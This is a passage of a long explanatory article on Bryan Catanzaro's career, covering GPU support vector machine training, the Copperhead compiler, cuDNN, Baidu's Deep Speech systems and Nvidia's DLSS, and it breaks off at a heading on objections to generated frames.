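# Bryan Catanzaro: career from parallel computing at Berkeley to applied deep learning research at Nvidia

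## Parallel computing and the Copperhead compiler at Berkeley, 2005–2011

Bryan Catanzaro is a computer scientist at Nvidia, which designs many of the chips that run AI models. He is vice president of Applied Deep Learning Research and one of three vice presidents who lead Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open language models, according to the January 2026 Interconnects interview *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. He came to AI from parallel computing, the study of how to make many processors work on one problem at the same time.

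### The end of faster processors

For decades a computer's main processor, the CPU, carried out a program's instructions in a single stream, and programs sped up largely because manufacturers kept raising the clock rate, the number of steps the chip takes per second. In 2001 Catanzaro was an intern at Intel, building circuits for future CPUs that the company hoped to run at 10 gigahertz (GHz), or 10 billion steps per second. He said in *Working AI*, a 2019 interview on the website of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, that they didn't reach that speed.

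Heat limited how fast processors could run. Switching transistors uses energy, and a faster clock means more switching and usually a higher voltage, so power rises more steeply than speed. Intel ran into this problem with Tejas, its planned successor to the Pentium 4. An early sample reportedly had a power rating of 150 watts at 2.8 GHz, according to TechSpot, compared with about 84 watts for a Pentium 4 at the same speed. Intel cancelled Tejas in May 2004. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on each generation of chips, and they used them to add processing cores. But a program written for one core doesn't benefit from a second unless somebody divides up the work.

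Catanzaro took his bachelor's and master's degrees at Brigham Young University, where he worked on number formats for FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture (SC18 conference biography, *Bryan Catanzaro*). In 2005 he began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Kurt Keutzer. The following year he and ten colleagues published *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* (Asanović, Bodik, Catanzaro et al., 2006), a long report on what the shift to multicore chips meant for programmers. Chip makers planned to double the number of cores each generation while keeping the old style of programming. Catanzaro and his colleagues expected this plan to bring diminishing returns by the time chips reached 16 or 32 cores. They wanted designers to aim for thousands of cores, with the overarching goal of making programs for such machines easy to write.

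That left open what anyone would do with thousands of cores. Catanzaro says he looked for applications that needed a lot of computation and whose algorithms would split into many parallel parts, which led him to machine learning. To make a program that tells a handwritten 3 from an 8, a programmer using machine learning supplies labelled examples and a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers, instead of writing the rule by hand. Training is the search for values of those numbers that make the model's answers match the labels. The search repeats the same arithmetic for every example. This is data parallelism, one operation applied to many pieces of data at once, and it is very well suited to a machine with many simple cores.

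Neural networks, the models that now dominate the field, consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple function, and training adjusts the weights. Catanzaro recalls that in 2005 people saw neural networks as a little old-fashioned and unlikely to solve anything important, and he says he was one of those who later had to change their minds. He started with a different kind of model, the support vector machine.

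### Support vector machines on a graphics card

The parallel hardware was originally built for video games. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, computes the colours of the pixels on a screen. Because the calculation is much the same for each pixel, designers devote most of the chip to arithmetic and comparatively little to managing complicated sequences of instructions. CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, lets programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. The programmer writes the instructions for one thread, and the GPU runs thousands of copies on different data. Threads are grouped into blocks. Threads within a block share a small, fast memory and can wait for one another, but communication between blocks is slow and restricted, which accounts for much of the work described below.

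Catanzaro dates his first use of CUDA to 2006, when David Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, visited Berkeley and encouraged people to try it. Catanzaro was building one piece of support vector machine training on an FPGA at the time, but he dropped the FPGAs after rewriting that piece in CUDA. The rewrite took about fifteen minutes, he told Interconnects, and the CUDA version ran roughly 200 times faster than his single-threaded CPU code.

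A paper followed two years later, and its numbers are smaller. To see why, it helps to know what the program had to do. A support vector machine sorts items into two classes. It treats each item as a point in space and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, with some tolerance for points on the wrong side. To classify a new point z, it computes

ẑ = sign( b + Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ, z) )

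Here the xᵢ are the training points, the yᵢ are their labels (+1 or −1), b is an offset, and Φ is a kernel function, which in the experiments measured how close two points are. Training finds the weights αᵢ. Only points with nonzero weights contribute to the sum, and these are called the support vectors.

Each weight must lie between zero and a fixed limit, and the weights multiplied by their labels must add up to zero. Changing one weight alone would break that balance, so a solver must change at least two at a time. Sequential Minimal Optimization, an algorithm by John Platt, changes two weights, updates a running error figure for every training point, uses those figures to pick the next two weights, and repeats. The steps have to go in order, but within a step the update for one point does not depend on the update for any other. In *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification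 on Graphics Processors*, Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer (2008) gave each training point its own thread. Picking the next pair does require communication, because it means finding the largest and smallest figures across all the points. Each block of threads first found its own extremes, and a second call to the GPU combined them.

They also had two rules for picking the pair. The more elaborate rule usually needed fewer steps, but each step took 1.9 times as long on average. It cut the time from 4,571 seconds to 1,441 on Forest, a data set of 561,012 points, but nearly doubled the time on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. The solver therefore timed both rules at intervals and continued with whichever was progressing faster.

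The three ran their GPU program on a GeForce 8800 GTX, a $300 gaming card, and compared it with LIBSVM, a standard program for support vector machines, running on a 2.66 GHz Intel Core 2 Duo. For classification, they also wrote a CPU program that was faster than LIBSVM.

| Data set | Training points | Training speedup over LIBSVM | Classification speedup over LIBSVM | Classification speedup over tuned CPU code |
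|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 7,291 | 8.8× | 81.1× | 23.9× |
| Face | 6,977 | 20.8× | 126.0× | 7.4× |
| Adult | 32,561 | 20.4× | 106.6× | 13.0× |
| Web | 49,749 | 14.8× | 100.5× | 14.8× |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 35.1× | 138.3× | 4.9× |
| Forest | 561,012 | 32.9× | – | – |

Training time on the Forest data set fell from more than 18 hours to 34 minutes. On the five data sets with classification results, the GPU system classified exactly as many test items correctly as LIBSVM did.

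The last column is more informative than the headline figures. LIBSVM classifies points one at a time and stores them in a format that can slow the arithmetic. When Catanzaro and his co-authors rearranged the data, called Intel's mathematics library and used both CPU cores, the CPU version of the MNIST test ran 28 times faster, and the GPU's advantage fell from 138 times to about 5. Most of the 138-fold speedup therefore came from better code and didn't require a GPU. They didn't build a tuned CPU version for training, so the 9–35× range compares the GPU only with LIBSVM, and better CPU code might have reduced those speedups.

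The factor of 200 that Catanzaro remembered does not contradict the published figures, because it refers to one piece of the training computation and they refer to the whole solver. The parts of a program that are not accelerated limit its overall speedup. If the piece accounted for 90% of the running time and nothing else changed, making it 200 times faster would make the whole program about 9.6 times faster. Catanzaro was also comparing against his own single-threaded code rather than a mature package, and he gave the number from memory about twenty years later. The number is good evidence for why he changed course, but it is not a reliable measure of how much faster GPUs were.

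He presented the work in Helsinki at the 2008 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings. In both interviews he remembers people there asking him why he had come. He says attendees cared about new mathematical frameworks for data, and those who trained models at all might do it on a laptop. Systems researchers did not think he was enough of a systems person. He says he felt marginalised, and there is no reason to doubt it, but the reviewers accepted the paper, and its survey of earlier work lists half a dozen attempts to train support vector machines in parallel. His work was unusual because it used a cheap graphics card and focused on the hardware. Catanzaro also did his first internship at Nvidia in 2008 and found that hardly anyone there was working on machine learning either.

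### Copperhead

The support vector code was fast partly because three specialists had arranged its threads, two-stage searches and memory traffic by hand. Few scientists with data to analyse could do the same. In a talk the same year, *A Map Reduce Framework for Programming Graphics Processors*, Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer proposed that a program should generate this kind of code. Copperhead, the subject of Catanzaro's doctorate, took the idea much further. It is a small parallel language inside Python, with a compiler that translates the code a person writes into code a machine runs.

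The choice of Python came out of a graduate seminar. Berkeley's Parallel Computing Laboratory first considered offering non-experts a new language, but its members soon concluded that non-experts rarely adopt new languages. David Patterson, Krste Asanović, Koushik Sen and Armando Fox then taught a course on making existing scripting languages parallel. According to Fox in *Getting Productivity and Performance with Selective Embedded Just-in-Time Specialization*, two projects grew from that course. Catanzaro wrote a single compiler, Copperhead, that had to handle everything, while the other project, Asp, written mostly by Shoaib Kamil, used many small compilers, each for one pattern of computation.

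Ordinary Python is slow at arithmetic because it inspects each value as it goes, to find out what kind of thing it is adding or multiplying. A Copperhead user keeps the program in Python and puts the marker `@cu` above the functions that need speed. Those functions must stay within a restricted subset of the language. The standard first example is saxpy, which multiplies every element of one list by a number and adds the matching element of another (the "s" stands for single precision, a 32-bit number format):

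```python
@cu
def saxpy(a, x, y):
    return map(lambda u, v: a * u + v, x, y)
```

With a = 2, x = [1, 2, 3] and y = [10, 20, 30], the function returns [2·1 + 10, 2·2 + 20, 2·3 + 30] = [12, 24, 36]. No result depends on another, so three threads can compute them at once. With a million elements, the GPU can spread the work over as many threads as it can run.

The operation `map` applies a function to every element in this way. `reduce` combines a list into one value, so with addition [12, 24, 36] becomes 72. Copperhead requires a combining function that gives the same answer in any order and grouping, because different threads will finish their shares at different times. `scan` keeps the running totals, here [12, 36, 72], which don't have to be computed from left to right. In one well-known method, the first round adds to each element its left-hand neighbour, giving [12, 36, 60], and the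 second adds the element two places to the left, giving [12, 36, 72]. A million elements need about twenty such rounds instead of a million steps.

Copperhead forbids loops that overwrite their data. A Python programmer could write saxpy as a loop that replaces each element of y in turn. That would be harmless for saxpy, but before running the loop in parallel, a compiler would have to prove that no pass relies on an earlier one. This can't be proved for some loops, because their passes do depend on each other. Copperhead avoids the problem by allowing only operations that are parallel by design, as Nvidia explained in a developer post introducing the language.

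Operations can also be nested, and this nested parallelism was the hard part of the research. For example, adding up each of the rows [1, 2], [3, 4, 5] and [6] gives [3, 12, 6], and the work can be done in parallel both across the rows and within them. Compilers for earlier data parallel languages commonly used flattening, which turns the nested operations into one operation on the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6], with markers showing where each row begins. In his thesis, *Compilation Techniques for Embedded Data Parallel Languages*, Catanzaro showed that flattening indiscriminately is inefficient on modern chips. His compiler instead matches the nesting of the program to the nesting of the hardware. It can spread an outer operation over blocks and an inner one over the threads inside each block, where partial sums stay in fast shared memory, or it can have a single thread run the inner operation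 sequentially.

The compiler also merges neighbouring operations. If a program runs saxpy and then adds up the results, a naive translation writes 12, 24 and 36 to the GPU's main memory and reads them back. The merged version adds each number to the total as soon as it's computed. This avoids moving the data to and from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation when the arithmetic is simple.

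Copperhead does all this while the Python program is running. When the program first calls a marked function, Copperhead infers the type of every value and rejects the function if it cannot. Otherwise, it generates C++ and CUDA code, which conventional compilers turn into machine code. It then stores the compiled code, so later calls have only 10 to 100 microseconds of overhead.

Catanzaro, the Nvidia researcher Michael Garland, and Keutzer reported in *Copperhead* (2011) that programs in the language needed on average 3.6 times fewer lines than their CUDA equivalents and ran at 45–100% of the speed of hand-written CUDA. The test programs included support vector machine training, which Catanzaro had worked on earlier, and a solver for optical flow, the estimation of how things move between video frames. The speed figures are more reliable than those from 2008 because the comparison was with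 well-optimised code for the same kind of chip. The line count is a weaker measure, because a programmer who has to recast a familiar loop as maps and scans may not find the shorter program quicker to write.

Copperhead had no classes, and users could not pass it functions from ordinary Python. The version that Nvidia described to developers accepted only flat, one-dimensional sequences, so it could not take the list of rows above, even though nested parallelism was a main claim of the thesis. Nvidia hoped to lift that limit and called Copperhead an experimental project.

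Catanzaro finished his doctorate in 2011 and joined Nvidia's research division, where he later wrote the prototype of cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks. Copperhead continued as an open-source project sponsored by Nvidia and gained support for multicore CPUs, but it never became a standard tool. Its installation notes, which name Catanzaro and Garland as the primary contributors, are for compilers from the time of CUDA 4.1, around 2012. In 2013 Nvidia promoted a different Python compiler for its GPUs, Continuum Analytics' NumbaPro. AnandTech's *NVIDIA and Continuum Analytics Announce NumbaPro, A Python CUDA Compiler* attributed Nvidia's interest to the number of people who already used Python.

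Catanzaro told Interconnects that around 2010, people who designed programming models for machine learning belonged either to a Python "tribe" or to a tribe around another language, Scala. He considered much of the Scala work technically excellent but thought it mattered less because the machine learning community had settled on Python. The community did settle there, and by 2019 his own laboratory did its research in Python with the neural network library PyTorch. But the choice of language only partly explains why tools succeed. Spark, a system for processing data across many machines, came out of Berkeley in the same period and became very widely used even though it was written in Scala, while Copperhead, which used Python, did not become widely used.

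## Neural networks on GPUs: cuDNN at Nvidia and Deep Speech at Baidu, 2011–2016

Catanzaro joined Nvidia's research division in 2011. As an intern at the company in 2008, he had told people there that it should do more machine learning, but he says it took a few years to make any headway. Nvidia "didn't really wanna listen to me", he told Interconnects. He was a new PhD, and the research division had plenty of independence but sometimes struggled to persuade the rest of the company. His opportunity came through Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford.

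### Three servers in place of a thousand

Ng was also working at Google, on a very large neural network that learned to pick out cats and other objects in YouTube images. Around 2011 he described the project over breakfast to Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist and a Stanford colleague. Dally recalled in Practical AI's *Artificial intelligence at NVIDIA* that he told Ng to use GPUs, then looked for somebody at Nvidia Research who could help. He chose Catanzaro, then a programming language researcher, to move the cat network onto GPUs. Catanzaro therefore had the support of Nvidia's head of research, even if the wider company took little interest.

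Google had trained the network with DistBelief, software that spreads one model over thousands of machines. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012), which Ng co-wrote, describes the system. The cat experiment ran for a few days on 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines. The network learned by reconstructing each picture from its own internal responses, and some of its units ended up responding to faces or cats even though the images had no labels.

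Few laboratories could get 1,000 machines. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) set out to repeat the experiment with commodity off-the-shelf (COTS) hardware, which anyone could buy. Catanzaro was the only author from Nvidia; the other five, including Ng and Adam Coates, were at Stanford.

Their cluster had 16 servers, each with four GeForce GTX 680 gaming cards, and the difficulty was getting GPUs in different servers to work together. If every GPU keeps a full copy of the network and works on different pictures, the GPUs have to exchange their results after each step. For 250 million weights, each exchange moves a gigabyte and takes at least 8 seconds over ordinary Ethernet, while the calculation takes milliseconds per picture. Coates and colleagues installed InfiniBand, a much faster connection common in supercomputers, and split the network across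 the GPUs instead of copying it to each one. With four GPUs, for example, each takes a 100×100 quarter of a 200×200 picture and computes the units that look at that quarter, so only units near a border need pixels from a neighbouring GPU.

Their first GPU code was also slow, running at 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. Each unit took input from a small window of the picture, so the full table of weights was mostly zeros, and standard routines for such tables are slow. The team changed the network so that whole blocks of units shared one window. This made the work for each block an ordinary matrix multiplication, and the main calculations ran at 700 to 885 billion operations per second.

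Three of these servers, with 12 GPUs in total, could train a network of a billion weights in a couple of days. All 16 could train a network of 11.2 billion weights, more than six times the size of Google's largest, in about three days. This supports Catanzaro's claim in *Working AI* that three GPU servers could replace 1,000 CPU servers, at least for this network. The team took Google's figures from publications instead of running the two systems side by side, and they tested only one kind of network.

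Dally later thought the project had used 48 GPUs, which matches neither setup. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), citing Wired, put the cost at around $20,000, compared with $1 million for Google's equipment. The lower figure must be for the three-server version, because 64 of the cards alone would have cost more than $30,000 at their launch price of $499 each.

The team could now train larger networks than it knew how to use, and the bigger network was worse at recognising things. In a network of 1.8 billion weights, the best single unit told faces from other images 88.2% of the time, where guessing would score 64.7%. In the network of 11.2 billion weights, the figure was 86.5%. For cats, the figures were 73.0% in the smaller network and 69.4% in the bigger one.

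### How cuDNN works

AlexNet, a convolutional network, had a different design that made better use of the hardware. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on GPUs with labelled images, and it won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012. By 2014 most entrants were using GPUs. Each software package for convolutional networks had its own hand-tuned GPU code, which needed retuning as the chips changed. Coates and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that a library could package routines like theirs. In *cuDNN*, Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) presented Nvidia's library of the same name.

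The main operation in these networks is convolution, in which a filter, a small grid of weights (say 3×3), slides across an image. At each position, the computer multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a filter that detects vertical edges can detect them anywhere in the image.

A 3×3 filter fits in nine positions on a 5×5 image, three across and three down, and covers 9 pixels in each. Writing the pixels for each position as a column turns the image's 25 pixels into a 9×9 matrix with 81 entries, where the centre pixel appears nine times and each corner pixel once. The filter becomes a row of 9 weights, and multiplying that row by the matrix gives all nine outputs at once. With 100 filters, there are 100 rows.

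This works well because matrix multiplication is the operation GPU programmers have tuned most thoroughly. It also does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory, and this ratio rises as the matrices grow. The drawback is that the copies take up a lot of memory. One layer in the 2014 benchmarks takes a batch of 128 inputs, each 64×64 with 96 channels, and applies 9×9 filters. In 32-bit numbers, the input fills about 0.2 gigabytes. The expanded matrix would need about 12.5 gigabytes, roughly the entire memory of the Tesla K40 used in the test.

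cuDNN never builds that matrix in the GPU's main memory. A fast multiplication routine already works in tiles: it brings a small block of each matrix into the memory on the chip, multiplies the blocks, and fetches the next ones in the meantime. cuDNN creates each tile of the expanded matrix only when the routine needs it. For every entry it works out which pixel belongs there and reads that pixel from the original image. In the 5×5 example, the first entry in the fifth column is the pixel in row 2, column 2. Finding it takes some extra arithmetic, including divisions, which cuDNN turns into cheaper multiplications and bit shifts.

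Chetlur and colleagues also considered two other methods. Fourier transforms reduce the arithmetic but need a lot of temporary memory, especially with small filters. Direct convolution can be very fast, but it needs many specialised versions because a convolution has 11 parameters. Krizhevsky's library, cuda-convnet2, used direct convolution and performed well on large batches of images but poorly on batches of 64 or fewer.

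On the K40, cuDNN ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2 and at 1.0 to 1.41 times the speed of Caffe, a popular neural network package from Berkeley. With only 16 images in a batch, it still reached 86% of its best speed. Adding cuDNN to Caffe made training on a standard model 1.36 times as fast, which Chetlur and colleagues describe as a 36% improvement, although training time fell by 26%. cuDNN's convolutions needed no extra working memory, but Chetlur and colleagues give no overall figure for the memory saved. On the five test layers, cuDNN reached only 23–35% of the K40's theoretical peak, which left room for improvement. Much of cuDNN's value was that people could train a standard convolutional network without writing any parallel code.

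### Who made cuDNN

Catanzaro says he had been working on a small GPU library for neural networks, and that Nvidia decided to turn this research prototype into a product after the Stanford paper attracted attention inside the company. In Dally's slightly different account, the software from the cat project itself "turned into cuDNN".

According to a LessWrong review of Stephen Witt's *The Thinking Machine* (2025), Catanzaro proposed in 2013 that Nvidia support the work, the software team reacted negatively, and he appealed to Jensen Huang, the chief executive. Huang studied deep learning intensively and soon made AI the company's top priority. The review is second-hand, but it is consistent with Catanzaro's memory that nothing happened for many years and then things changed very quickly.

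The 2014 paper has seven authors. The first five, Sharan Chetlur, Cliff Woolley, Philippe Vandermersch, Jonathan Cohen and John Tran, were at Nvidia. Catanzaro, by then listed at Baidu, is sixth, and Evan Shelhamer of Berkeley is last. Catanzaro's biographies give him a more central role. His SC18 biography describes his work on libraries as having "culminated in the creation of the widely used CUDNN library", and TWIML AI's *Parallelism and Acceleration for Large Language Models with Bryan Catanzaro* (2021) introduces him as one of cuDNN's "founders/creators".

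Catanzaro is accurately described as one of cuDNN's creators. The 2013 and 2014 papers support an important early role for him, because they share a central technique, which is to adapt the structure of a fast matrix multiplication by changing which values it fetches. He is the only author the two papers share, although the first also acknowledges Woolley. But a prototype needs much more work to become a library that Nvidia can test and maintain across many chips, and most of the 2014 paper's authors were still at Nvidia when it came out. It is unclear how much of his original code survived.

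### Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab

Catanzaro left Nvidia in 2014, as the company was starting to share his view. He told Interconnects that he was succeeding there but wanted to learn from a broader group of people who were applying machine learning to business problems. Ng encouraged him to join the Silicon Valley AI Lab of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Coates also worked there, as did Awni Hannun, the lead author of the lab's first speech system, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. According to his own biography, Catanzaro worked with Coates and Ng to create systems for "training and deploying" speech recognition.

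A conventional speech recogniser was a chain of parts that specialists built and tuned separately. One part turned sound into hand-designed features. An acoustic model matched these to phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and a dictionary listed the phonemes in each word. Other parts adjusted for the speaker or the background noise. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) replaced nearly all of this with one neural network that converts sound to letters.

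The input is a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each pitch in each short slice of time. The network has five hidden layers. Four of them process each slice separately, except that the first also takes in a few neighbouring slices. The other is recurrent, so its result for one slice feeds into its calculation for the next, and it runs through the recording both forwards and backwards. For every slice, the network gives a probability to each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a blank. To get text, the system merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks.

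Training such a network has an awkward problem, because a transcript gives the words but not when each letter occurs. Suppose a recording of "hi" has three slices. Writing the blank as _, five sequences give the right answer: hhi, hii, _hi, h_i and hi_. A method by Alex Graves and colleagues, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), counts them all. It minimises

loss = −log Σ_ℓ Π_t p(ℓ_t | x)

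where x is the sound, ℓ is one of the acceptable sequences and ℓ_t is its symbol at slice t. The product is the probability of one sequence, and the sum adds up the probabilities of all five. Nobody has to mark where the "h" stops.

The system kept one separate component, a language model, which scores how plausible a string of words is from counts in a large body of text. Hannun and colleagues combined it with the network's output because the network could misspell words by writing them as they sound, such as "bostin" for Boston. In a later nine-layer version, the language model cut the error rate on one English test from 14.9% to 9.5%.

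Hannun and colleagues chose a simple network partly because it would run fast. They used only one recurrent layer because that kind of layer is the hardest to parallelise, since each slice can't be processed until the one before it is finished. They also split each recording in half between two GPUs. The first GPU worked forwards from the beginning while the second worked backwards from the end. When they reached the middle, they exchanged results, and each then processed its own half in the other direction. The team used cuDNN for the first layer.

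The standard score is the word error rate, which is the number of words wrong, missing or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. On the full Switchboard Hub5'00 test of telephone conversations, Deep Speech scored 16.0% after training on 2,300 hours of speech, against 18.4% for the best earlier published system. When trained on only 300 hours, it scored 25.9%.

The lab also tested Deep Speech on noisy recordings. For training, it had mixed background noise into thousands of hours of speech, and had played noise through headphones to the people it recorded so that they would raise their voices naturally. On 82 noisy clips, Deep Speech had an error rate of 19.1%, compared with 30.5% for Google's service, the best of four commercial ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because the lab created the test itself and used only ten speakers. On clean clips the two systems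 had almost the same error rate, which suggests that training with noise helped.

### Deep Speech 2

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) extended the approach to Mandarin and made the network much bigger. The best English model had 11 layers, seven of them recurrent, and 100 million weights. The Mandarin version output characters directly from a set of about 6,000, with no pronunciation dictionary and no special treatment of tones. The English training data totaled 11,940 hours. In one experiment, the error rate fell from 29.2% with 120 hours of training data to 13.8% with 1,200 hours and 8.5% with 12,000.

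Training one model would have taken three to six weeks on a single GPU. The lab cut this to three to five days by using 8 or 16 GPUs, each of which kept a full copy of the model and worked on different recordings. This arrangement had been impractical for the cat network in 2013, but now eight GPUs sat in one server and could exchange results much faster. It still took careful programming to add together the GPUs' gradients, the lists of proposed changes to the weights, after each step.

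The lab wrote its own version of ring all-reduce, a known method for summing gradients across GPUs. With four GPUs in a ring, each divides its gradient into four pieces. It passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that piece and passes the total on. After three rounds, each GPU holds one finished piece, and three more rounds copy the finished pieces to all the GPUs. No GPU has to collect all the data, so none becomes a bottleneck. On eight GPUs, exchanging gradients during one pass through the English data took 41 minutes, compared with nearly 14 hours using the standard OpenMPI software. Over a full run, training was 2.5 times faster.

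Moving the CTC calculation from the CPU to the GPU saved another 95 minutes per pass in English. The team also wrote their own memory allocator, because the standard ones slowed some runs by more than half. Sixteen GPUs together sustained about 50 trillion operations per second, around half their theoretical peak. This was Catanzaro's kind of work, but the papers don't identify who did which part, and the order of the authors doesn't show it either. *Deep Speech 2* lists its 34 authors alphabetically. Catanzaro is fourth of 11 on the first paper, but that list is also alphabetical except for Hannun at the start and Coates and Ng at the end.

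Amodei and colleagues also paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to transcribe the English tests. The figures are word error rates, so lower is better.

| Test | Deep Speech | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, read aloud (1992 set) | 4.94% | 3.60% | 5.03% |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, clean | 7.89% | 5.33% | 5.83% |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, harder | 21.74% | 13.25% | 12.69% |
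| American and Canadian accents | 15.01% | 7.55% | 4.85% |
| Indian accents | 45.35% | 22.44% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise | 67.94% | 21.79% | 11.84% |

Deep Speech 2 was more accurate than online workers at transcribing clean, read speech but clearly less accurate in noise. The workers were not professional transcribers, and they spent about 27 seconds on a five-second clip. The lab used the better of two attempts at each clip, which made the human score harder to beat. Most of the workers were in the United States, which may be why they did so badly with Indian accents.

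On 100 short Mandarin voice queries, the system had a character error rate of 3.7%, compared with 4.0% for a group of five people working together, but the sample was too small to show which was more accurate. On 250 clips, the system had an error rate of 5.7%, compared with 9.7% for one person.

Error rates on the clean LibriSpeech test have since fallen below 2%. In 2026, speech recognition is becoming one ability of general AI models. Nvidia's speech team, for example, now considers itself part of Nemotron because language models have to take in audio.

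The lab also had to make the system practical for live use. A network that runs backwards through a recording can't start until the speaker has finished, so the version for Baidu's servers ran only forwards, with a short look ahead. A scheduler grouped requests from different users so that the GPU could process them together. With ten people speaking at once, half the transcripts were ready within 44 milliseconds of the end of speech. The Mandarin error rate rose slightly, from 5.81% to 6.10%.

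Catanzaro stayed for about two years and says he learned a lot, especially from Ng. But he told Interconnects that working in California for a Chinese company restricted the work he could take on, though he did not say how. While he was thinking about what to do next, Huang asked him to come back to Nvidia and build a laboratory.

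## Building Applied Deep Learning Research at Nvidia: DLSS and Megatron

Catanzaro wasn't sure he should go back. Nvidia had grown a lot since he left in 2014, and he wondered whether it had "already tapped out". He told Interconnects that about ten companies were working on rivals to its GPUs and that Google had its own AI chip, the TPU. The people at Nvidia won him over. Huang had run the company since founding it in 1993, and Catanzaro thought Huang and the other long-serving leaders stayed because they loved the work. One of them was Jonah Alben, the head of GPU engineering, who is Catanzaro's boss.

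The Applied Deep Learning Research (ADLR) lab began in 2016 with Catanzaro as its only member. Three years later he led 40 researchers, according to *Working AI*. He remembers struggling to explain why he was building an AI lab inside Nvidia, because the company wasn't doing much AI. Even after the success of cuDNN, Nvidia mainly sold chips and software that other people used for AI. ADLR's job was to build prototypes that showed Nvidia new ways it could use deep learning itself.

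The lab worked on graphics and vision, speech and audio, language, and chip design. In speech, Ryan Prenger, Rafael Valle and Catanzaro built WaveGlow (2018), a network that turns spectrograms into speech much faster than real time. In chip design, Rajarshi Roy and colleagues, including Catanzaro, trained a network to design adders, the circuits that add numbers, by trial and error. Its 64-bit adders were up to 25% smaller than equally fast ones from a commercial tool. The lab's best-known projects came from graphics and language.

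### How DLSS fills in an image

A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, and a game normally computes a colour for each of them dozens of times a second. Deep Learning Super Sampling (DLSS) lets the game render an image half as wide and half as tall, with 2.1 million pixels, and uses a neural network to produce the full-sized image. The network runs on Tensor Cores, the parts of the GPU built for matrix multiplication.

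One small image doesn't contain enough information to do this well. A wire thinner than a pixel can fall between the points where the game samples the scene, so it doesn't appear in the image. In a 2020 talk, which Wccftech's *NVIDIA DLSS 2.0 Behind the Scenes* summarised, the Nvidia researcher Edward Liu explained how to use several frames instead. The game moves its sampling points by a fraction of a pixel from frame to frame, so a wire that one frame misses may show up in the next. If nothing in the scene moves, four small frames contain as many samples as one full-sized frame.

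Usually something does move, and the old samples are then in the wrong place, so the game also supplies motion vectors, which record how far each visible point has moved since the previous frame. If part of a car door is now at column 500 and has moved six pixels to the right, its earlier colour is at column 494. This doesn't work for a patch of road that the car has just uncovered, because the previous frame has no colour for it. It can also go wrong when a shadow crosses the door, because the old colour is out of date. Older methods used hand-written rules to discard such samples. In DLSS, the network learns from examples how much weight to give old and new samples.

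The first version of DLSS, released in 2018, needed a separately trained network for each game. In March 2020 Nvidia announced DLSS 2.0, which Burnes (2020) described in *NVIDIA DLSS 2.0* as a new and improved network. It used one network for all games and ran twice as fast, according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA DLSS 2.0 Arrives With Improved Image Quality* (2020). It also made better use of earlier frames and removed limits on which graphics cards and resolutions it supported. Nvidia said the results were comparable to normal rendering, with the game drawing only a quarter to a half of the pixels. The single network probably mattered most for adoption, since a studio no longer had to wait for Nvidia to train one for its game. By March 2026 more than 750 games had DLSS, according to Nvidia.

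Nvidia's biography of Catanzaro says he "helped lead the team that invented DLSS 2.0". The credits in Nvidia's technical report on DLSS 4, which came out in 2025, show more clearly how the work is divided. They list 30 people who worked on the components of DLSS 4, such as Robert Pottorff on frame generation. Catanzaro appears in a separate group of five for "Technical Strategy & Leadership", with Jason Mawdsley, Timo Roman, Andrew Tao and Liu.

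### Fifteen pixels in every sixteen

Catanzaro told Interconnects in January 2026 that AI models from his team render 15 of every 16 pixels a gamer sees. The figure applies to DLSS 4 with two features turned on. With upscaling in "performance" mode, the game renders only one in four pixels of a frame, and Multi Frame Generation then creates three whole frames for each one the game renders. The game therefore renders one pixel in 16.

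The fraction depends on the settings. In "quality" mode, the game renders an image about two-thirds as wide and two-thirds as tall, so with the same frame generation, AI produces eight pixels in nine. In performance mode without frame generation, it produces three in four. Multi Frame Generation also requires a GeForce RTX 50 series card, so the figure of 15 in 16 never applied to gamers in general. Nor was it still the maximum when he said it. DLSS 4.5, launched that same month, can generate five frames for each rendered one, according to Nvidia's *Upgrade to GeForce RTX 50 Series*. That raises the maximum to 23 in 24.

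DLSS generates new frames to go between pairs of frames that the game has rendered. DLSS 3 ran its whole network for each new frame. In DLSS 4, one part runs once for each pair of rendered frames, and a much smaller part runs for each new frame. Generating a 4K frame took 3.25 milliseconds with DLSS 3 on an RTX 4090 and takes about 1 millisecond with DLSS 4 on an RTX 5090, though some of that gain comes from the newer card. DLSS 4 also replaced the convolutional networks used for upscaling with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

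Catanzaro says all this makes the GPU ten times more power efficient, and his HumanX conference biography repeats the number, but neither gives a measurement. Nvidia's DLSS 4 report lists frame rates 4.7 to 8.2 times higher than normal rendering in a selection of popular games. If the card used the same power either way, it would produce roughly five to eight frames with the energy normally needed for one, counting generated frames as equal to rendered ones. Ten is plausible for favourable settings, but it is his estimate and may not be typical.

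### Objections to generated frames

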